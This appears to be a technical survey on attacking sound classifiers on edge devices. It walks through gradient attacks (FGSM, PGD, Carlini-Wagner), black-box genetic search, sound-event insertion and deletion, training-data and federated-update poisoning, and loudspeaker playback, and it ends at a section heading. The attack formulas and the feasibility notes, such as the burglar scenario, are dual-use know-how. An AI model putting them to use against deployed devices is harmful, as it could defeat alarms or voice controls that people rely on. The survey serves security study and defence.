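# Adversarial and data-poisoning attacks on sound classifiers that run on edge devices

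## Sound classifiers on edge devices and the four places they can be attacked

A sound classifier is a model that labels short stretches of audio, such as a spoken command, a siren or the rumble inside a train. On edge devices (phones, smart speakers, watches, hearing aids, street sensors), the classifier runs on a chip close to the microphone, so the audio does not have to be sent to a data centre. Most of these classifiers are small neural networks trained on thousands of labelled recordings.

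In an adversarial attack, an attacker adds a small, specially computed change, called an adversarial perturbation, to the sound that reaches a trained classifier. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the recordings or labels from which the classifier learns. Attackers can also tamper with the files that devices and servers exchange to keep the classifier up to date. There is little security research on the smallest devices. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted about 347 publications from 2015 to 2023 on machine learning for microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside small appliances, and only nine on its security.

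### One second of sound

Suppose a person says "stop" to a smart speaker. The microphone converts air pressure into a voltage, and a converter records that voltage as a number 16,000 times a second. The device then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of sound energy over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device* (Warlewski, Czeczko and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Samsung in which each column of the picture covers 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds. Each column starts 256 samples after the previous one, which gives about 62 columns per second.

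The spectrogram is much smaller than the recording. In *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*, Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues (2025) tested grids of up to 30 bands by 63 columns, or 1,890 values, on three microcontrollers. Their features were MFCCs, which are made by applying one more compression step to the band energies. The spectrogram discards the exact shape of the wave and most of the fine frequency detail, so an attacker who alters the waveform cannot change the label unless the spectrogram also changes.

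The next stage is the network. One of the two Samsung networks has 27,228 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It stores each in 8 bits, a form of quantisation, so they take up about 27 kilobytes. The network outputs a score for each of eleven labels, which are ten command words and one class for everything else. This takes about 10 milliseconds on an Arm Cortex-M55 chip running at 196 MHz. The music stops if "stop" has the highest score.

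Edge devices vary widely in memory and speed. *SpotOn*, by Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen, uses a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, to represent a smart speaker and a SensorTile board to represent a watch. The Pi has 4 GB of memory and a 1.5 GHz processor, while the SensorTile has 128 KB and runs at 80 MHz. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) reports that on still slower chips, such as the one in the AudioMoth wildlife recorder, computing the spectrogram takes longer than running the network.

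Pi-class boards have more computing capacity. The hearing-device prototype in *Enhancing Situational Awareness in Wearable Audio Devices* (2025) processes a second of audio in a small fraction of a second. In *SincDPNet* (2026), a study of bathroom activity recognition, even the Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, with 512 MB of memory, processes sound faster than it arrives. Larger networks can still strain these boards, as Grau-Haro, Ribes-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Comprehensive Evaluation of CNN-Based Audio Tagging Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* after running a range of models for 24 hours each.

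| Device | Work | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M55 microcontroller, 196 MHz | Keyword spotting on a running stream | about 10 ms per decision | Warlewski and colleagues |
| AudioMoth recorder, 48 MHz | Spectrogram alone, 3-second clip | 162 to 273 ms (estimate) | *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | Labelling and locating sound events, 1-second clip | 38 ms | *Enhancing Situational Awareness in Wearable Audio Devices* |
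| Raspberry Pi 4B | Tagging a 10-second window | under 0.25 s for small networks, 2 to 3 s for the largest | Grau-Haro and colleagues |

A server could run a far bigger model, but sending it the audio would delay every command and put household conversations on someone else's computer. Bartoli and colleagues note that Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri therefore detect their wake words on the device and use the cloud only afterwards. A local classifier also works without a connection. However, running the model locally weakens security because every buyer of the product has a copy of it.

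### Three tasks

Keyword spotting means recognising a small fixed set of spoken words on the device, without full transcription. Echo speakers do this continuously for the word "Alexa". Amazon said a new chip in the Echo Dot Max, launched in 2025, improved wake-word detection by over 50 percent, but the announcement gives no test conditions.

Sound event detection identifies which sounds occur in a recording and when each starts and stops. The Apple Watch Series 12 notifies its wearer of sirens, alarms and doorbells, even when the iPhone is elsewhere. Police use related technology to find gunfire. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the city owns 291 sensors, whose maker uses machine learning to classify gunshot-like sounds, and that its council voted in December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on another five years of the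 service. The article does not make clear whether the classifier runs on the sensor. Officers can listen to the audio in near-real time and so catch some errors.

Scene classification assigns one label to the surroundings. Phonak hearing aids use it to choose how to process sound, and Phonak's *ML Fact Sheet* lists six classes, among them speech in noise, music and the inside of a car. This classifier relies on classical machine learning, so not every attack on neural networks works on it. The hearing aid also applies a rule before it acts on a label. *AutoSense OS™ AI 8.0 provides a more natural listening experience* (Preuss and Müller, 2026) describes the newest version, in which the threshold for leaving the loud-noise programme is lower than the threshold for entering it. On a 30-minute recording of a canteen lunch, the new version stayed in the programme throughout, while the previous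 version left it during quieter stretches. A rule like this should also make a brief disturbance less effective, though the company designed it for comfort and did not test it against attackers.

Acoustic scenes are hard to classify even without an attack. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with ten scenes, one-second clips and a limit of 128 kB per model. The best of twelve teams reached 61.5 percent accuracy. The Samsung keyword spotter reached 93.8 percent with a far smaller network, so the same number of errors under attack would reflect a different amount of damage in each task.

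### Four points of attack

An attacker can reach a classifier through the sound at the microphone, the training data, the model updates that devices send to a server, or the model file that devices receive.

To attack at the microphone, the attacker needs a loudspeaker within range or some way to feed an audio file to the device. Jabbeen and colleagues assume an attacker who never touches the device and plays computed noise while the owner speaks. The microphone picks up both sounds, so a smart door stays shut when the owner says "open", or opens when the owner says something else. The harm is immediate and normally ends when the noise stops. Many researchers leave out the loudspeaker and add the perturbation directly to the audio file, which is easier for the attacker than airborne playback, where a loudspeaker plays the sound to the device's microphone.

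An attacker can poison training data by adding recordings to a collection that a developer will use, or by changing its labels. Developers of sound classifiers rely heavily on shared collections. The winning team in the 2025 scene contest first trained its networks on CochlScene, a set of 76,115 crowdsourced clips, and gained between 3 and 6 percentage points on two network designs. There is no sign that anyone has poisoned CochlScene, but an attacker could contribute to a collection that accepts clips from many strangers. The harm appears after training, perhaps months later, on every device that runs the model. If the poison plants a backdoor, the classifier behaves normally until somebody plays the trigger, the sound that sets off the hidden behaviour.

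Model updates exist only where developers use federated learning, which trains one shared model on many devices whose recordings stay where they are. The server sends the current weights (the network's parameters) to a group of devices. Each device trains on its own clips for a while and returns the changed weights, its model update. The server then averages the updates, usually by a rule called federated averaging, or FedAvg, which counts each device in proportion to the number of clips it trained on:

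$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \dots + n_K w_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

Here $w_{\text{new}}$ is the shared model after the round, $w_k$ the weights that device $k$ returns, $n_k$ its number of clips, and $K$ the number of devices in the round. A device with 300 of the round's 3,000 clips contributes a tenth of the new model.

An attacker who controls one of these devices, or can pass off a program as one, can return any weights, regardless of what the microphone recorded. Basic FedAvg also relies on each device to report its own $n_k$. The harm enters the shared model when the server next averages the weights, and it reaches every participant with the following download.

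To tamper with the model file, an attacker must control the developer's server, the software that prepares the file, the network path to the device, or the device's own memory. The altered model takes effect when it is installed and stays until somebody replaces it. Huckelberry and colleagues score attacks on this update mechanism at 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale of severity, and score adversarial examples and backdoors at 4.2 each. Part of the gap comes from their assumption that adversarial examples and backdoors require physical access to the device. An attack that plays noise from a loudspeaker across the room needs no such access and would score higher.

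Even an untampered file may differ from the model that the developer tested. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, point out that preparing a model for a device can change its numerical precision and organisation. Their paper is about agents built on large audio language models, but small classifiers go through the same kind of conversion when they are reduced to 8-bit precision.

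### What attackers know and want

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the labels it predicts. Some studies, such as Jabbeen and colleagues', add a grey-box case in which the attacker also sees the score for every label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account, and a defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it has not been tested well.

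White-box knowledge is fairly plausible on consumer devices because an attacker can buy the product and try to read the model out of its memory. Huckelberry and colleagues rate this attack as low in complexity, although the safeguards built into many microcontrollers can block it. If that fails, the attacker can play sounds to the device at home and watch its responses, a type of attack that needs hundreds to thousands of queries.

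Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want any error, such as a speaker that misunderstands every command. Others want a specific error, such as "open" in place of "stop", which is harder to produce because only one of the wrong labels will do. For detectors, the two main errors are the missed alarm, when a real gunshot or siren goes unreported, and the false alarm, when the device reports one that never happened. A burglar needs the classifier to miss the breaking glass, while someone who wants to waste police time needs a false alarm. Buchanan notes that gunshot detection systems have trouble with both types of error even without an attacker.

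The basic measures are clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the same share under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that get the wrong label the attacker wanted. Robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100 percent. For example, if a model labels 950 of 1,000 clips correctly without an attack, its clean accuracy is 95 percent. If, under a targeted attack, it labels 400 correctly, gives 300 the attacker's chosen label and gives 300 other wrong labels, its robust accuracy is 40 percent and the attack success rate is 30 percent. The success rate rises to about 32 percent if the researcher counts only the 950 clips that the model originally labeled correctly, assuming all 300 chosen-label errors came from these. Researchers therefore have to state the denominator each time. They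 also have to state the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any input value, because almost any model fails if ε is large enough.

### What makes a test realistic

Six constraints separate a result on a desktop computer from one that applies to a device in use.

- Memory: one second of 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples per second fills 32 kB, a quarter of everything the SensorTile has, before the device has computed a spectrogram or loaded a network. A defence that needs a second network may simply not fit.
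- Latency: the Samsung system makes a decision every 128 milliseconds. Any defence has to share that interval with the spectrogram and the network.
- Continuous listening: a real device does not know when a word will start. A Samsung network that examined back-to-back one-second windows was right on 92.8 percent of neatly cut clips, but on only 49.8 percent once half a second of silence on either side pushed words across the boundary between windows. Running it eight times a second restored accuracy to 97.1 percent, at eight times the computing cost. Attackers face the same problem of alignment. Frequent decisions also multiply small error rates: the Samsung system makes 28,125 an hour, so a defence that caused one extra false alarm per thousand decisions would add about 28 an hour.
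- Room acoustics: sound weakens with distance and reflects off walls, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, stress in their review of attacks on voice systems. Microphones differ too. The baseline model in the scene contest scored 62.8 percent on recordings from a high-quality recorder and 42.6 percent on those from one simulated device that it had not met in training.
- Private data: when recordings stay on the device, the server cannot listen to the clips behind a suspicious update. Data from different homes also differ in kind (researchers call such data non-IID), so an unusual update may come from an honest household with a noisy dog.
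- Limited attacker access: real attackers control some share of the clips, some number of devices and some number of queries. A test that grants them half of all devices, or unlimited queries, measures a worst case, and its result should carry that label.

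## How a small change to a sound is computed to mislead a classifier

Developers train a sound classifier by changing its weights to lower its loss, a number that measures its error on each clip. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. A keyword spotter that gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a recording of "stop" has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. An attacker who has read the model out of a purchased device can keep the weights fixed and change the sound to raise the loss.

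### Maximising the loss within a budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the clip as a list of sample values, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ the loss. The condition under the maximum prevents any single sample from changing by more than ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label $t$, such as "open", minimises $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ instead. Mądry and colleagues worked on images, but the formula does not depend on what the numbers in $x$ represent.

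For 16-bit audio, each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, which software usually divides by 32,768 to get a value between −1 and 1. A budget of ε = 0.01 therefore allows a change of about 328 steps out of 32,768. Suppose the speech has a root-mean-square level (a kind of average amplitude) of 0.1. A perturbation that uses the whole budget on every sample has a level of 0.01, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

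$$20 \log_{10} \frac{0.1}{0.01} = 20 \text{ dB}.$$

For quieter speech, at a level of 0.01, the same ε gives 0 dB, and the noise is as strong as the voice. ε is therefore a poor guide to audibility unless the researcher also states how loud the recordings were. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, found a similar problem with limits on a perturbation's total size rather than its size at each sample. One such limit corresponded to a median signal-to-noise ratio of 84 dB on one-second keyword clips and 91 dB on five-second environmental sounds. The clips had the same average level, and the fivefold difference in length is enough to produce the 7 dB gap.

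### One step, and why it adds up

To find a good $\delta$, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a list of 16,000 numbers for a one-second clip, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when that sample's value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use in training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network. For a small perturbation, the change in loss is roughly the sum of each gradient value times the change in its sample. Each term in that sum is largest when the sample moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

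$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for images.

A very simple model shows why such small changes can matter. Take a scorer that multiplies each of 16,000 samples by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. A perturbation of size 0.01 whose signs all match the weights shifts the score by

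$$16{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.16.$$

Random noise of the same size has the wrong sign about half the time, so most of its contributions cancel. With 16,000 samples, weights of size 0.001 and a change of 0.01 per sample, it typically shifts the score by $\sqrt{16{,}000} \times 0.001 \times 0.01$, or about 0.001. The aligned perturbation shifts the score about 126 times as far. It also outweighs much louder sounds, since speech at a level of 0.1 that matched the weights only by chance would typically contribute about 0.013. Training makes the weights match speech better than chance, but less closely than the perturbation, which matches the sign of every weight.

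The difference is this large because the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the random shift grows only with its square root. For five seconds of audio and weights of the same size, the aligned shift is 0.8 and the random shift is about 0.003. A classifier that copes well with traffic noise at 20 dB may therefore still fail under computed noise at 20 dB, so testing with random noise cannot replace testing with an attack.

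Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly, like the scorer above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against this as a full explanation, from a test on image classifiers whose output consists of many linear pieces joined together. If the explanation were right, an ordinary input and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. They usually did not, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The arithmetic still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but a gradient computed at the original clip becomes less accurate as the clip moves away from it, which is a good reason to take more than one step.

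### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is normally smaller than ε. If a sample is more than ε from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.01 and $\alpha$ = 0.004, a sample that starts at 0.200 might move to 0.204, then 0.208, then 0.212, which the projection reduces to 0.210. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the sample can reverse direction, which is impossible in FGSM.

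Because the network is not linear, PGD can stop at a change that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, and the team conjectured that other methods based only on gradients would not do much better. Researchers therefore often use PGD as the standard test of a classifier's resistance to attack, though its strength depends on the settings.

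### The smallest change that works

An attacker can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest perturbation that produces the wanted label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues proposed this approach for images in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later built on it with a better loss term. The manual of a widely used software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), gives the Carlini-Wagner objective as

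$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, before conversion to a probability. The term $\|x'-x\|_2^2$ adds up the squared changes to all the samples. The term $\ell$ measures how far the wanted label $t$ is behind its strongest rival. If "stop" has a score of 6 and "open" a score of 4, then $\ell$ is 2 with κ = 0. Once "open" is ahead, $\ell$ is zero, and the optimiser only has to make the perturbation smaller. Setting κ to 3 would require "open" to lead by 3 points, which costs a larger change but makes the wrong label less fragile.

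If the constant $c$ is too small, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, and if $c$ is too large, the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. The library runs a binary search for the smallest value that works, so it repeats the whole optimisation several times.

The squared-size measure allows a few large changes, so it does not enforce a limit of ε on every sample. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) includes a version of the attack for that limit, which penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold round by round. The paper explains that penalising only the largest change makes the process oscillate, because when the optimiser reduces that change, the second largest takes its place.

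*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) compares these methods on three sound-classification tasks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the classifier's accuracy after an untargeted attack, and the second is the share of clips to which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in a targeted attack.

| Attack | Speech Commands (35 words) | UrbanSound8K (10 sounds) | Urban scenes (10 scenes) |
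|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 91.1% / 3.6% | 48.5% / 12.2% | 13.3% / 14.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 54.4% / 12.6% | 43.1% / 30.2% | 6.6% / 77.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 22.4% / 66.2% | 4.7% / 92.2% | 0.3% / 96.7% |

FGSM had little effect on the keyword model but a large effect on the scene model. This fits the argument about input length, since the scene clips last ten seconds and the keyword clips last one. However, the networks also differ, and the scene model misclassified almost a quarter of clips before any attack.

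The PGD figures probably understate what PGD can do, because Bhattacharya and colleagues set the step equal to the whole budget. Starting from the clean clip, the ten steps could then only change each sample by −0.01, 0 or +0.01 from its original value, with nothing in between. The Carlini-Wagner attack did not have to stay within ε = 0.01, so its higher success may come partly from larger changes. It was also slow, taking 38.6 seconds for a ten-second scene, against 6.6 seconds for PGD and 1.9 for FGSM. All the attacked models were large networks rather than models for small devices.

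### The spectrogram in the way

All these methods need a gradient with respect to the waveform, but most sound classifiers convert the waveform to a spectrogram before it reaches the network. In early 2018, Carlini and Wagner (2018) published *Audio Adversarial Examples*, which describes targeted attacks on DeepSpeech, a system for full speech transcription. They had worked out how to compute a gradient efficiently through the layers that produce its spectrogram and MFCCs. In the same month, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) wrote in *Did you hear that?* that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through such layers.

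The solution is to write the feature computation as ordinary mathematical steps. The device multiplies each short window of samples by waves of different frequencies, squares and adds the results to get energies, sums the energies into bands and takes the logarithm. Each of these steps has a derivative, so the attacker can chain them together:

$$\nabla_x L = J(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_S L$$

Here $S$ is the log-mel spectrogram, and $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of every spectrogram value with respect to every sample. Software libraries now compute these derivatives routinely, and Bhattacharya and colleagues used a front end that allows this in their attack.

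The spectrogram records the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so doubling the energy in a nearly silent band changes its value as much as doubling the energy in a loud one. A faint sound in a quiet band can therefore have a large effect, unless the front end adds a constant to every energy before taking the logarithm. The windows also overlap, so each audio sample in the Samsung keyword spotter contributes to about four columns. An attacker who works on the waveform cannot change one cell of the spectrogram without changing its neighbours.

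Many researchers avoid all this by perturbing the spectrogram directly. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied FGSM, an iterative version of it and the Carlini-Wagner attack to two-dimensional images of environmental sounds. They considered waveforms much harder to attack because five seconds of medium-quality audio contain 110,250 values. Having more values makes each optimisation take more computation, but by the argument above it also gives the attacker more small changes to add up. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes a white-box attack that also starts from the log-mel spectrogram.

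Park and colleagues point out that log-mel features are non-linear and cannot be inverted exactly, so a limit on changes to the features does not translate into any particular limit on changes to the waveform. Because overlapping spectrogram columns share samples, some altered spectrograms do not correspond to any sound. In *Attacks on the neural network and defense methods*, Korenev, Belokrylov and colleagues (2024) attacked mel spectrograms of spoken digits with perturbation sizes (ε) from 0.05 to 1. At an ε of 0.95, accuracy fell from 99 percent to 17 percent under FGSM and to zero under PGD. They did not convert ε into a change in the sound, so it is unclear whether a listener would notice it.

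Perturbing the spectrogram is a reasonable way to test the network alone, and a realistic threat if malicious software on the device can edit the features. An attacker with just a loudspeaker or an audio file can perturb only the waveform.

### Attacks that use only the model's answers

An attacker who cannot read the weights has to learn from the model's responses. Alzantot and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Their target was a small keyword spotter with 90 percent accuracy on Speech Commands. The search began with a population of copies of the clip, each with random noise in some of its samples. The program sent every copy to the model, used the probability of the wanted label as the copy's fitness $s_i$, and chose parents with probability

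$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where a low temperature $T$ favours the fittest copies more strongly. It then mixed pairs of parents to make children, added a little more noise to some of them and started again, stopping when the model gave the wanted label or after 500 rounds.

Alzantot and colleagues took 500 clips, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to make the classifier label each clip as each of the other nine words. They succeeded in 87 percent of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The noise changed only the lowest 8 bits of each 16-bit sample, which limits the change to about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 successful clips, and gave the original word 89 percent of the time and the attacker's word 0.6 percent of the time. The researchers fed the files directly to the model and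 left playback through loudspeakers for later work.

Another research group repeated the attack with 1,800 new clips. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) reports that the model gave a wrong word for 1,672 of them, or 93 percent. This is consistent with the 87 percent figure, which counts only clips where the model gave the exact word the attacker wanted.

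The attack that Alzantot and colleagues describe as black-box needs the probability of each label, but a smart speaker shows only the action it takes. The attack also needs many queries, one for every copy in every round. With a population of 100, for example, 500 rounds could take 50,000 queries, or about 14 hours if the attacker had to play one-second clips to a real device.

Attackers can also estimate the gradient by changing one sample at a time and observing the effect on the score $g$:

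$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{g(x + \delta e_i) - g(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $e_i$ is zero except at sample $i$, so each sample needs its own query. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, calculated that one full gradient for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries. A one-second keyword would take 16,000. They therefore used a genetic search until the output was within two letters of the target phrase, then estimated the gradient for only 100 random samples per round. Against DeepSpeech, this produced the exact phrase for 35 of 100 clips after up to 3,000 rounds. A classifier with ten labels should be easier to push towards a chosen output, because full transcription has far more possible outputs.

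### Inserting and deleting sound events

A sound event detector is harder to attack than a keyword spotter because it gives many answers at once. Its output is a grid with a row for each kind of event and a column for each short time frame, and each cell shows whether that event is happening then. Earlier attacks mostly targeted speech, or classifiers that give each clip a single label, which Subramanian and colleagues attacked in 2019 and 2020.

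*Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (Su, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Mirage and Mute, an attack that changes chosen cells of the grid. "Mirage" inserts an event that never took place, such as a dog barking, and "Mute" deletes one that did, such as a door opening. The attacker chooses an event and a time span, which together form a target region $T$, and sets the target value $y^*$ in those cells to 1 for insertion or 0 for deletion. The perturbation covers only that time span. Limiting the change to $T$ is difficult because detectors use context, so noise in one second can alter the model's output for the seconds around it, or for other events in the same second.

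Su and colleagues deal with this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \tau} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in T} \Big[y^*_{ij} \log p_{ij} + (1-y^*_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\Big]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the detector's output for event $j$ in frame $i$ after the perturbation, and τ serves the same purpose as ε. The preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ is the same sum over the cells outside $T$, with the detector's original output in place of $y^*$. It rises whenever the perturbation changes an output that the attacker wanted to preserve. A larger α reduces these unwanted changes but makes the intended edits less likely to succeed.

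The experiments used two detectors. The CRNN, an older design that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, was tested with τ = 0.02 and α = 10, and ATST-SED, a newer Transformer model, with τ = 0.05 and α = 50. The 1,000 test clips came from DESED, which has ten-second clips, and TUT-SED, whose longer recordings were cut into 25-second pieces. Each edit lasted three seconds. The comparison attacks were a Carlini-Wagner attack over the whole clip; FAAG, which perturbs only part of it; and ARO, which uses acoustic features to help attacks carry over between models.

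Their attack success rate is the share of target cells that changed as intended, so it counts cells rather than clips. The unintended editing rate is the share of cells outside the target that changed by mistake. Editing precision is the share of all cells, inside and outside the target, that ended up as the attacker wanted.

| Attack | CRNN: success | CRNN: unintended | CRNN: editing precision | ATST-SED: success | ATST-SED: unintended | ATST-SED: editing precision |
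|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.30% | 12.23% | 87.84% | 99.11% | 3.57% | 96.51% |
| FAAG | 76.65% | 2.13% | 97.45% | 50.86% | 0.52% | 98.03% |
| ARO | 92.79% | 14.56% | 85.59% | 99.20% | 3.55% | 96.53% |
| Mirage and Mute | 81.81% | 5.18% | 94.56% | 91.77% | 0.67% | 99.11% |

Su and colleagues lead with Mirage and Mute's editing precision, which is 94.56 percent on the CRNN and 99.11 percent on ATST-SED, but its success rates are 81.81 and 91.77 percent. The two measures differ because the target is a small part of the grid. For example, three seconds of one event in a ten-second clip with ten possible events is 3 percent of the cells. The reported rates imply that the target made up about 2 percent of the cells for the CRNN and 3 percent for ATST-SED. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have an editing precision of about 98 percent on the CRNN, which is better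 than Mirage and Mute, and 97 percent on ATST-SED, which is only 2 points worse.

The success rate and the unintended editing rate are more informative together. Mirage and Mute succeeded less often than Carlini-Wagner and ARO but made far fewer unintended changes, and it succeeded more often than FAAG while making somewhat more. Its more impressive result was on ATST-SED, where it changed more than nine in ten target cells and fewer than one in a hundred of the others. With three edits of two seconds each, the success rates were 82.96 percent on the CRNN and 96.57 percent on ATST-SED. Su and colleagues suggest that the CRNN resisted better because it combines several models. That may be right, but the attack on the CRNN also had a budget less than half as large.

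The noise was moderately quiet, with a signal-to-noise ratio over the whole clip of 20.16 dB on the CRNN and 13.55 dB on ATST-SED. In a ten-second clip of even loudness, the ratio inside the three perturbed seconds would be about 5 dB lower.

Mirage and Mute is a white-box attack on digital files, so the attacker needs the detector's weights. The attacker also needs the finished recording, because the perturbation fits only that recording. The attack suits someone who can alter stored or streamed audio before the detector receives it. A burglar who wants to hide the sound of breaking glass could not compute the perturbation in advance, because the recording does not exist until the glass breaks.

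### Attacks that drop the waveform budget

Some of the newest attacks no longer compute a separate perturbation for each clip within a limit of ε. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a network to produce the perturbation in a single pass. The network changes the compressed representation inside a neural audio codec, a program that encodes sound compactly and decodes it again, and the limit applies to that change instead of the change in each sample. The slow optimisation happens only once, during training, and each clip then takes under 7 milliseconds on a graphics card, well within the 128 milliseconds between decisions in the Samsung keyword spotter. The targeted success rate was 97.2 percent on UrbanSound8K, 94.1 percent on urban scenes and 77.7 percent on Speech Commands, where an older kind of generator reached 93.6 percent.

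Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, replace the original recording altogether. Many audio systems reuse CLAP, a family of public models that match sounds with text descriptions. The paper's baseline is ordinary PGD on the waveform, computed against four public CLAP models at once. Its new attack first trains an audio generator on one class of sound, such as a cat's meow, and then steers it towards new meows that CLAP scores as a gunshot. The attack makes ten candidates, keeps those that at least one of two independent audio models recognises as a meow with at least 90 percent confidence, and selects the strongest.

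Both attacks were tested on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, two collections of environmental sounds, without querying the final target. The waveform attack often matched or beat the new attack on the CLAP models themselves, but the generated sounds carried over better to other systems and also worked when played through a loudspeaker.

There is no original recording to compare the sound with, so ε and the signal-to-noise ratio are undefined, and the claim that it is still a meow depends on the two audio models that checked it. Torp and colleagues have not yet run a listening study, and a classifier's mistake counts as an attack only if people would still hear a cat.

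## Attacks played through the air and attacks on unseen models

An attack is easiest when the attacker has the classifier's weights and can feed it a file directly. Someone outside a house has to use a loudspeaker and may not have a copy of the model. Playing a perturbation through the air weakens it, as does using it on a different model. Attackers respond to both problems similarly, by computing the perturbation against many playback conditions or models at once instead of one.

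### What a perturbation loses on the way to the microphone

Loudspeakers and microphones respond more strongly to some frequencies than others. In *AdvPulse* (2020), Li, Wu and colleagues played a tone sweeping from 2 Hz to 20 kHz through a set of desktop speakers, and the part below 50 Hz came out clearly weaker. A device that samples 16,000 times a second cannot record anything above 8 kHz.

The room then adds echoes. The microphone receives the sound directly and again, a little later, from each wall. Engineers describe this pattern by the room impulse response $h$, which is what the microphone would record after a single click. The perturbation arrives as a sum of delayed and weakened copies of itself:

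$$(\delta \otimes h)[n] = \sum_k h[k]\,\delta[n-k]$$

A reflection that travels 17 cm farther than the direct sound arrives half a millisecond late, which is 8 samples at 16 kHz, or half a cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone. It therefore partly cancels that tone but strengthens a 2,000 Hz tone. Moving the loudspeaker by a few centimetres changes which frequencies are weakened. A perturbation works because thousands of tiny changes shift the classifier's output in the same direction, and echoes misalign some of them. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), which covers speaker-recognition systems, a single reflection that the attacker did not model can distort the signal by more than the attack's margin.

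Background noise covers the faintest parts of the remaining perturbation. Timing is also a problem, because a perturbation computed for one recording is matched to it sample by sample, but a person talking to a smart speaker starts at an unknown moment and never says "stop" exactly the same way twice.

### Averaging over rooms, delays and voices

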